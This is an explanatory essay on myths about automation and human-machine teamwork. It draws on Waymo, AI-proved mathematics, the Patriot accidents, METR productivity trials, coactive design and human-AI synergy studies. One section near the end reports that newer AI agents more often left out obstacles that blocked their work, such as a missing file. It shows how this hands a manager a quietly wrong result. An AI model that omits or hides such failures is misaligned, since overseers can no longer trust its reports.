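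These records cover the whole work system, including the assistants, and nobody has run the same fleet without them. But an assistant who takes seconds to answer can't help a car avoid a child who runs into the road, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the software. The assistants may still prevent some crashes indirectly by keeping cars out of awkward places, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the difference. On the evidence so far, the car drives more safely than the people it replaced.

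### Which human jobs would remain

A Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but struck a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, where it stayed until the police arrived. A human driver would have done these jobs after the crash, and skill at driving isn't enough for all of them.

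The limits claim and the joint-work claim can now be applied to each thing that people did.

| What people did | Would a better car take it over? |
|---|---|
| Confirmed that a dark intersection was safe to cross | Yes |
| Judged whether a school bus had its signals on | Yes |
| Called 911 after a collision | Probably, since a car could place the call itself |
| Decided to suspend the service during the power cut | Partly, though the company would still answer for the decision |
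| Moved two cars by hand while working as emergency responders in San Francisco | Partly, though responders would still need a way to tell a car to move |
| Chose the destination | No |

Better software can replace most of the work that Waymo pays assistants to do, which is in the upper part of the table. The joint work that remains is mainly with passengers, police officers and firefighters, who do not work for Waymo. A car that drove flawlessly but ignored a firefighter's signals would resemble the troublesome colleague in the essay.

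This weakens the essay's case against smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues are right that a capable machine still has to coordinate with people, but that doesn't mean its owner must employ more of them. A robotaxi company could eventually need far fewer assistants even as its cars got much better at responding to a raised hand. The same could be true of a ship. But a ship's crew also has to repair equipment and fight fires far from shore, so the robotaxi record is weak evidence about how many sailors the Navy needs.

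### Mathematics without a human referee

Unlike a robotaxi, which always has other people around it, a mathematical proof can be correct even if nobody reads it, so mathematics is a demanding test of both claims. AI advanced very quickly in mathematics in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in early December, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

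At first, people were still needed to check the machine's proofs. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something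 already established. A human referee then adds nothing useful by rereading the steps for gaps.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person who writes it in Lean forgets "greater than 2", Lean will accept a one-line disproof, because 2 is even and isn't the sum of two primes. Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than refereeing a long proof. So the limits claim, which still held for nine referees in May, applies to much less once a proof is in Lean.

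The joint-work claim has better support. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026 (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

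Suppose a model proves a theorem, Lean accepts the proof, and nobody looks at it again. The theorem is certain, but no person understands more mathematics than before. If the goal is human understanding, people are part of the task, as a student is part of a tutor's task. A stronger model that proves a thousand more theorems in the same way will not get closer to that goal.

The medalists have an obvious stake in a definition of mathematics that keeps mathematicians at its center. But in 1994, when no computer threatened mathematicians' jobs, the Fields medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that their real product is human understanding.

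A more serious difficulty is that understanding requires people to read the work, but not necessarily to help produce it. Students learn calculus from textbooks they did not help write. A model might find a proof alone and then explain it so well that mathematicians understood it fully. To conclude that people should share in the search, the medalists would also have to assume that people understand a result better when they have struggled to find it. Teachers rely on something like this when they set exercises, but this assumption about how people learn could turn out to be false if the explanations become good enough.

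Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November. This collaboration doesn't settle which claim is right, because a mathematician may work with a model to make up for its weaknesses, to understand the result, or to get a paper published.

The goal also depends on who wants the theorem. Along with the Hirsch disproof, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under constraints such as a limited number of trucks. The number of arithmetic steps in the algorithm doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have, a property researchers had long sought. A delivery company that solves such problems every night wants a correct schedule, and it could use the algorithm without anyone on its staff knowing why it works. A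 mathematician who wanted to know why could study the proof.

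## What changes when a machine takes over part of a job

Most machines take over only part of a job. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that help of any kind changes the task itself. A writer who swaps a pencil for a computer can revise a page much faster, but can't work during a power cut and has to know how to type, save and recover files. Myth 6 is the contrary belief that a machine simply substitutes for whoever used to do its part of the job, or multiplies what that person can do, and leaves the rest of the work as it was. The authors think this myth is tempting because an outside observer sees only that the job gets done better or faster.

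### From lists of strengths to the substitution myth

The aim of early automation was simply to give machines any tedious, dirty or dangerous task that they could do better, faster or cheaper than people. During and after the Second World War, researchers tried to make this choice systematic with lists of what people and machines each do better, such as Fitts's list. Function allocation grew out of this work.

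Whether a person or a machine is better placed to do a task can change during a single shift. An air traffic controller who needs no help with six aircraft may need a lot with 20. Researchers therefore proposed adaptive function allocation, which moves tasks between person and machine as circumstances change. Some tasks would never move, because only people could exercise sophisticated judgment and only machines could make extremely precise movements. Where their abilities overlapped, software would assign each task to whichever was free.

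Moving tasks around like this creates new work. Suppose software takes over three of the controller's 20 aircraft. The controller still has to keep the other 17 clear of those three, and so needs to know where the software will send them. When the software hands them back, the controller has to work out what they have been doing. Woods and Klaus Christoffersen had earlier given the name "substitution myth" to the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that allocating tasks is never a simple transfer of responsibilities, and they would rather engineers design for the ways people and machines rely on each other.

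The essay commends the Defense Science Board's report, but in the report's covering memo, the task force's co-chairs proposed basing design on the "explicit allocation of cognitive functions" to people and computers. The allocation could vary by mission phase, which is close to the adaptive approach that the essay criticizes as inadequate. The essay doesn't mention the disagreement, although Woods belonged to the task force.

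The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the same memo criticizes designers for neglecting the collaboration between computer and operator. The essay gives good reasons to think that dividing tasks between person and machine is not enough, but it gives no reason to think designers can skip that step. A drone's designers, for example, still have to decide whether the pilot or the software lands it.

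### Where the new work comes from

A reporter who used to spend three hours typing up each recorded interview might now get a transcript from software in two minutes. She has to coordinate with the software, for example by telling it which voice belongs to whom, and monitor the result by playing back the passages she plans to quote. If the software has confused two speakers throughout, she also has to recover from the mistake, perhaps an hour before her deadline. She also loses a benefit of typing that nobody would have listed as a function, which is that she knew the interview almost by heart by the time she finished.

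If a task takes time *t* by hand, the machine saves time on average only when

*a* + *v* + *p* × *c* < *t*

where *a* is the time spent giving instructions, *v* the time spent checking the result, *p* the chance that the result is bad, and *c* the time it takes to put a bad result right. Suppose the reporter spends 10 minutes on instructions and 45 on checking, and one transcript in ten needs two hours of repair. Her average is then 67 minutes instead of 180. The software is well worth having, although it isn't a simple substitute for typing. For a short interview that she could type up in 15 minutes, the same 10 minutes of instructions would use up most of the benefit.

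Buyers can easily see *t*, because it is the work that disappears, but the other terms are harder to see in advance. Hoffman and colleagues made the same point about military equipment in 2018, listing monitoring among the additional tasks operators must take on with automation.

### Eight promised benefits

The essay's main evidence on this point is its table of eight promised benefits, from the 1997 handbook chapter "Automation Surprises". The five rows below matter most for Myth 6. The examples do not come from the essay.

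| Promised benefit | What happens in practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people's hands | New kinds of mental work appear, often at the wrong times | Air traffic control changes the runway, and the pilots have to reprogram the flight computer just before landing |
| The machine directs people's attention to the right answer | People have more activities to follow and fit together | A nurse hears alarms from six monitors and has to work out which of them have the same cause |
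| People need to know less | People need new skills, and may lack the context to make decisions | A driver who always follows satellite navigation loses the signal in an unfamiliar part of town |
| The machine makes work more flexible | Extra options and modes create new kinds of error | A pilot enters an angle of descent while the autopilot is in a mode that expects a speed of descent |
| People make fewer errors | Errors arise between people and machines, and the machine can hide information | A spreadsheet adds perfectly but conceals a wrong formula that a clerk with a pencil would have noticed |

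The other rows cover changes in people's roles and habits, the need for machines to be good team players, and the new kinds of feedback people need.

In most rows of the table, both columns can be true. A flight computer may save its crew hours of work while cruising but add five frantic minutes of work before landing. Whether the crew is better off depends on the size of each effect, which the table doesn't give. The table is a good list of things to look for when somebody installs a machine, but a buyer can't use it to decide whether to install one.

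The flight computer is also an example of what the essay calls "clumsy automation". Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, had used the phrase for automation that reduces people's work when they have little to do and adds to it when they are busiest. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers who believe Myth 6 build such machines, then try to fix the resulting problems with more automation of the same kind, which gives the crew another device to manage when it is already busiest.

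People with better tools often stay just as busy for another reason, which Woods and Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems. According to this law, every system operates at full capacity, so people soon use any improvement to achieve "a new intensity and tempo of activity". If transcription software saves the reporter two hours per interview, her editor may start asking for twice as many.

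This law is too sweeping, since a family that buys a dishwasher doesn't start eating more meals. It also describes how managers and users choose to use a machine, rather than a defect in the machine. If a reporter does twice as many interviews and is just as tired as before, the newspaper has still gained something, even if the reporter hasn't. The law therefore counts against the promise of a lighter workload, but not against the promise of more output.

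### The Patriot accidents of 2003

One example is Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots down the hostile ones. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* reports that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. In nine, they successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot killed three aircrew when it shot down a British Tornado, which its software had classified as a radar-seeking missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

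The Army originally decided against using Patriot in automatic mode because the weapon was so lethal. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, so defending against them required automatic mode. The crew's job then became supervising the software as it identified and engaged targets, and overriding it if they thought it was wrong. The batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down, according to the military news site Breaking Defense.

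A crew can do this job only if its members know when to doubt the software. Operational tests since the 1980s had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not solve the problem, and the Army did not account for the known failures in its training or procedures. Training emphasized rote drills, and commanders stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the weapon without question. The Army tended to form crews from a unit's newest soldiers and soon moved them to other jobs. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had reduced both the crews' experience level and their training. One officer told researchers, in effect, that the Army had thought an automated system did not need well-trained crews.

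Those researchers came from the Army Research Laboratory and began work in early 2004. John Hawley, a psychologist there, described the review in the Armed Forces Journal article *Not by Widgets Alone*. The general who requested the review worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory traced the accidents to decisions that developers and trainers had made years earlier. It did not blame the crews, who had done what the Army had trained them to do.

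The software's history made the crews' task even harder. Breaking Defense, citing Hawley, reported that much of it came from Safeguard, an older program for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, where software with the same accuracy would need much closer supervision. For example, if the software recognizes every missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, only about one alarm in 1,000 is false when 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft are in range. With 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft, half the alarms are false.

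The accidents are strong evidence against treating Patriot as a substitute for skilled operators. Automation made the crews' task harder, but the Army trained and staffed them as though it had become easier. Breaking Defense reports that after the Tornado was lost, the Army introduced safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, yet a Patriot unit still shot down the F/A-18. According to Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, the two accidents were only a week and a half apart, which was far too little time to turn a novice crew into experts.

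The accidents are weaker evidence about automation in general. Both began with a machine's mistake, and a better classifier would have prevented them even with the same crews. Manual control would also have been too slow to be much use against the nine ballistic missiles. CNAS, a think tank that published a later report by Hawley, attributed the accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

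Others put more weight on institutions. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot accidents as a case study in its theory of how the military buys and develops software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defense system to show that organizations can use the same technology very differently. But the Navy's record is also flawed. *Machine Failing* includes the case of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. These explanations fit well with the essay's, because an organization that believes machines replace expertise has a reason to buy the machine and cut the training.

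### Programmers who thought they were faster

A randomized trial of AI programming tools offers a more direct test, because it measured the same kind of work with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measurements. The programmers had contributed to their large, mature open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

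The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%.

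Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the two together would take about 15 minutes. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

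A reader of the essay would expect this pattern, but the programmers misjudged it even after experiencing it. The trial's setting was unusually hard for an AI assistant, though. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers knew a great deal about them that nobody had written down. AI slowed them more on problems they knew well. Becker and colleagues said that AI might save people a lot of time when starting a small new project, and that better models might soon help even these experts.

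METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. The intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

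METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save substantial time. So the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they had misjudged how much.

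Another problem with the second experiment supports the essay. Some programmers could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. AI had changed their job from doing one task at a time to supervising several, much as experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run and step in when needed. Others said they now picked different kinds of tasks, or that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI. Completion times are less useful for comparing work with and without AI when the job has changed in these ways.

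Asking people does not solve the measurement problem. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they reported that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

### More code, but not much more software

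Faster programmers help a company only if the rest of the process keeps up. If writing code takes up a fraction *f* of the work on a new feature, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, the total falls to

1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

of what it was. With *f* at 40% and *s* at 3, the feature takes 73% as long as before. Even instant coding would leave 60%. This limit would apply to a perfect substitute that changed nothing else, so a disappointing total is no evidence against Myth 6. To refute the myth, someone has to show that the remaining 60% has changed too.

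Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a change in records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms. They compared changes in output at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. Completed work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the code.

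The colleagues who review code therefore had more to read, and more of it needed correcting. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. Their estimates for AI agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, which is consistent with the essay's warning about staffing. The data end in March 2026, so they don't rule out later job cuts.

A separate study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found larger gains that shrank in the same way. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

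### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues reported a similar pattern in research. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists put most of that time back into research, as the law of stretched systems predicts. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data.

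AI also gave the scientists the new work of checking its output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. That is substantial, but a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours.

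The backlog is harder to interpret. A chemist with 40 plausible ideas and time to test five may be better off than one with only five ideas, if she can pick the good ones. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so it may be changing which questions they ask as well as how fast they answer them.

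These are people's own estimates, and METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings. As Hall noted, the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI to scientists, ran the study with its own AI laboratory and an MIT group. But it had little commercial reason to exaggerate backlogs and checking, so those findings are more credible than the reported saving of seven hours.

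Records of how scientists use AI give some support to the finding about checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. The records don't include checking done outside the chat, such as by experiment.

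### Whether these are costs of transition

A defender of automation could accept all of this and reply that the extra work is temporary. On this view, people check and repair because today's machines make mistakes, and better machines will make fewer.

The programming evidence partly supports the reply. In about a year, METR's estimates went from a 19% slowdown to a probable speedup. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps, but it does show that a better model can greatly reduce the time people need to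 get a result.

Outsiders know less about the companies that use AI most heavily. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The costs in the reporter's formula will not all fall together. Repairs become rarer as *p* falls. Checking takes less time only if people can safely check less, and someone who can't tell which answers are wrong may have to check them all, even if only one in 100 is wrong. Quick automatic checks can solve this in some fields, as the proof checker Lean does for mathematics. They help a biologist much less, because a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble that he does not expect the cost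 of checking to disappear as models improve, at least in the short and medium term, because replication, clinical testing and expert judgment are central to science.

AI may also take over some of the later stages. Demirer and his co-authors expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found, and an AI that reviewed code well would shorten the queue that Chen and Stratton observed. Work might then have to wait for whoever decides which features customers want. Better machines will not remove the extra demands that managers make when work speeds up, because the machine's faults don't cause those demands.

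Recovery may even get harder, because people get less practice as failures become rarer. This problem does not necessarily ease with time. The Army knew about the Patriot system's misclassifications for well over a decade, through several rounds of upgrades, and did not prepare its crews for them. An organization that wants people to be able to step in has to keep training them after the machine seems to have made training unnecessary.

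The transition may also be long. If a tool stays the same, its users have to learn only once which of its answers to distrust. A programmer who learned this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 has since had to learn it again for several newer models, which make fewer mistakes but sometimes different ones.

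## Designing for interdependence, and whether joint work beats the machine alone

Bradshaw and colleagues wanted machines that can work with people as well as do things for them. Bradshaw and Johnson, a co-author of the essay, helped develop a method for designing such machines, called coactive design. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes the method for robot builders, who had plenty of general advice about teamwork but little idea how to turn it into software.

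The method starts from what each party can do alone. Johnson and colleagues use "capacity" for the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a job requires. A robot that fetches a can of soda needs the refrigerator's location, the ability to open it, and enough battery charge. If it lacks any of these, it depends on someone else. Interdependence is the set of relationships that people and machines use to manage such dependencies when they do a job together.

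Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job can't go ahead without help. A robot that can't open the refrigerator, for example, needs somebody to open it. Others are soft, meaning help only makes the job quicker or more reliable. A person who tells the robot that the soda has run out saves it a trip, although the robot could have found that out itself.

Function allocation deals fairly well with hard dependencies because it is based on who can do each task. It tends to miss soft ones, since a task that already has an owner doesn't seem to need anyone else. Johnson and colleagues think good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle soft dependencies, but they give no data for this.

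Help can also create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer needs a human guide but needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to look at the whole job again after each change.

### Observability, predictability and directability

According to Johnson and colleagues, joint work requires three properties that solo work does not. Observability means teammates can see what a machine is doing and what it knows about the task and its surroundings. Predictability means they can rely on its next actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence it by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

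A passenger in a driverless car might see on a screen that the car has detected a cyclist, know that it will wait behind her, and ask it to take the next right turn instead. The same properties apply to people. A robot that works beside a carpenter has to be able to tell what the carpenter is doing, and the carpenter has to respond to its warnings.

Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each of the three properties to support the kinds of help the designer has chosen. Designers should not maximize them all, because an operator who sees every sensor reading may overlook the one that matters.

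"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" illustrates designing for interdependence with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer, and if nobody answered in time, it decided for itself. This arrangement requires that the person can see the obstacle, that the robot asks before going ahead, and that the answer changes what the robot does.

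Waymo's cars now send very similar questions to their remote assistants. The three properties let a person help, but the person can still give a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

### Who could help to pick up a hose

The best-documented use of coactive design was in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US military's advanced research agency set up to encourage the development of robots that can help after disasters. The first round, in June 2013, took place entirely in simulation, with each team remotely operating a humanoid robot called Atlas. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

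Johnson and Bradshaw's institute entered a team, which did an interdependence analysis of picking up the hose. The team split the job into steps, listed what each step required, and rated how well the robot or the operator could do it alone. It then rated whether the other could help, and whether that help would be essential, make the step more reliable or only make it faster. The original table uses colors for the ratings. Four of the steps are rated roughly as follows.

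| Step | Robot alone | How the operator could help | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Could not recognize it | Could recognize it easily on video | A virtual hose that the operator drags into place in a 3D model |
| Take each step toward it | Had to balance by itself | Hardly at all, because of a network delay of at least half a second | A very reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Usually could | Usually could | Controls for either to do it, and a virtual arm that turned red if the real arm couldn't reach |
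| Check the grip | Could not | Could, with a clear view | A view of the scene from any angle, since the hand hid the hose from the robot's camera |

The analysis led the team to automate more of the walking, because nobody could help in time. The team kept two imperfect methods for positioning the hand. If one works 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their failures are independent, at least one will work 94% of the time.

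The virtual hose provided both observability and directability. The robot's estimate of its position drifted as it moved, and the virtual hose drifted with that estimate. The operator could see the error as a gap between the virtual hose and the real one on the video, and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such adjustments in the competition.

The operators gave 99% of their arm commands through the virtual arm and the other 1% by controlling the joints directly. Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five hose runs would have failed without direct joint control, which an engineer tidying up the software might well have removed because it was used so rarely.

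### From a fixed script to one the operator can correct

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt as a script, a sequence of actions that the robot could replay. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but an operator who spotted a problem still had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

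In the competition, the team used about ten scripts in each of its five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, operators paused scripts nine times and corrected seven actions per run. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

Recovery matters a great deal in a long task. Suppose a run has *n* scripts, each script works with probability *p*, and the operator rescues a failed one with probability *r*. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing the run is

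(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)^*n*

A run of ten scripts, each succeeding at the team's rate of 84%, would succeed only about 17% of the time if nobody could recover from a failure. If the operator could rescue 90% of failed scripts, the run would succeed about 85% of the time. The 84% already includes the operators' corrections, so scripts running entirely alone would probably have done worse.

A better robot could also replace the operator. By the formula, raising *p* from 84% to 98.4% would have the same effect as a 90% rescue rate. That would have been a huge, though not impossible, improvement for a robot in 2013.

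### What the Robotics Challenge can show

The institute's team won the virtual round with 52 of 60 possible points, although its robot fell 12 times. The runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), scored 39. Twenty-six teams from eight countries had qualified. DARPA had limited communication with the robot to encourage autonomy, but the institute's team chose to communicate more and accept a penalty.

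The team then came second in the December 2013 trials, which required a real robot. It came second again in the June 2015 finals, behind a team from the South Korean university KAIST. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it much less likely to fall, so hardware was important too.

Another team in the finals, from WPI and Carnegie Mellon University, put more weight on avoiding failures than on recovering from them. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the team's robot completed seven of the eight tasks on both days. The team was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a physical reset.

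These results show that a team using coactive design could compete with the best in the world, but not how much the method contributed, because nobody built the same robot without it. The institute's programmers may simply have been better, and they had put a lot of effort into walking. Johnson and colleagues were also judging their own method, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. The sequence of scripts comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same people tried three designs for one job, but the paper gives no failure counts for the two earlier designs.

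The competition also could not show that joint work beats a machine working alone, because all the teams it compared had human operators working with robots.

The robots were also much less capable than today's. The institute's team decided against writing software to recognize the hose because it "would never be as reliable as the human". That was sensible, given that the team had nine months to prepare. But machine vision has improved greatly since 2013, and an engineer repeating the analysis today would have to check whether the human is still more reliable.

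### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

Designers may not always need to provide much observability. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Common Challenges and Breakthroughs*, Bradshaw argued that people would understand a machine's intentions better if its workings were easier to see. The roboticist Manuela Veloso replied that in some cases people don't need to monitor or understand a robot if they trust it to ask for help when necessary.

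Veloso's point is a good one, and Waymo's service largely works this way, since nobody watches a car for its whole trip. But this approach relies on the robot, rather than a person, to detect that it is in trouble and request help at the right moment.

Some of the newest AI agents have become worse at reporting problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that got better results on demanding tasks. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

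Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the October file is missing. If the agent mentions this, the manager can probably find the file in a minute. If it doesn't, the manager gets an 11-month total that looks like a total for the year. If sales were steady, the figure would be about 8% too low, an error small enough to miss. The agent needed help that the manager could have given, but the manager didn't know to give it.

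OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The manager ends up with the same wrong total whether or not the models intend to deceive anyone. The finding also shows that observability does not automatically improve with ability, or even with good behavior in other respects.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions without training a new model, by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Johnson and colleagues would call this adding observability to the design. Customers who build their own agents on the same models may have to write similar instructions themselves.

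### Whether the combination beats the better party

Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval the Defense Science Board's view that the best capabilities come from people and machines working together. Researchers have since tested this claim in many experiments, though mostly with software that gives advice rather than with robots.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together, so they could separate two easily confused questions. They use "augmentation" for people doing better with AI than without it, and "synergy" for the combination doing better than either alone.

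They measured both with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

For augmentation, *g* was 0.64, which means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. For synergy, *g* was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average it would have been better to leave the job to either the person or the AI, whichever was better at it.

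| Kind of experiment | Synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| Person better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each worked alone | −0.54 |

The most important results are in the last two rows: the person and the AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

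One set of experiments illustrates why. It used the same design for two tasks, picking out fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs, with an AI system that was 73% accurate at both. People alone got 55% of the reviews right, and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. With the birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with help, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

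Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people and AI make their mistakes independently. Exactly one of them would then be right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds, and the person's choice between the two answers matters only in these cases. To get the measured scores, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of these cases for reviews and 86% for birds. Always choosing the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of these cases for reviews.

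To improve on the better party, a person therefore has to judge these disagreements better than someone who always sides with that party. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right about 95% of the reviews and people still about 55%, the AI would be right in 94% of the cases where only one of them was. People would have to pick the right side more often than that to improve on the AI alone.

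### Newer studies with generative AI

Most of those experiments used an older kind of AI, which sorts or predicts rather than writing text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with data up to October 26. They used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

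The pattern was the same, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). People again gained most from AI where it outperformed them, which is also where their help was least needed.

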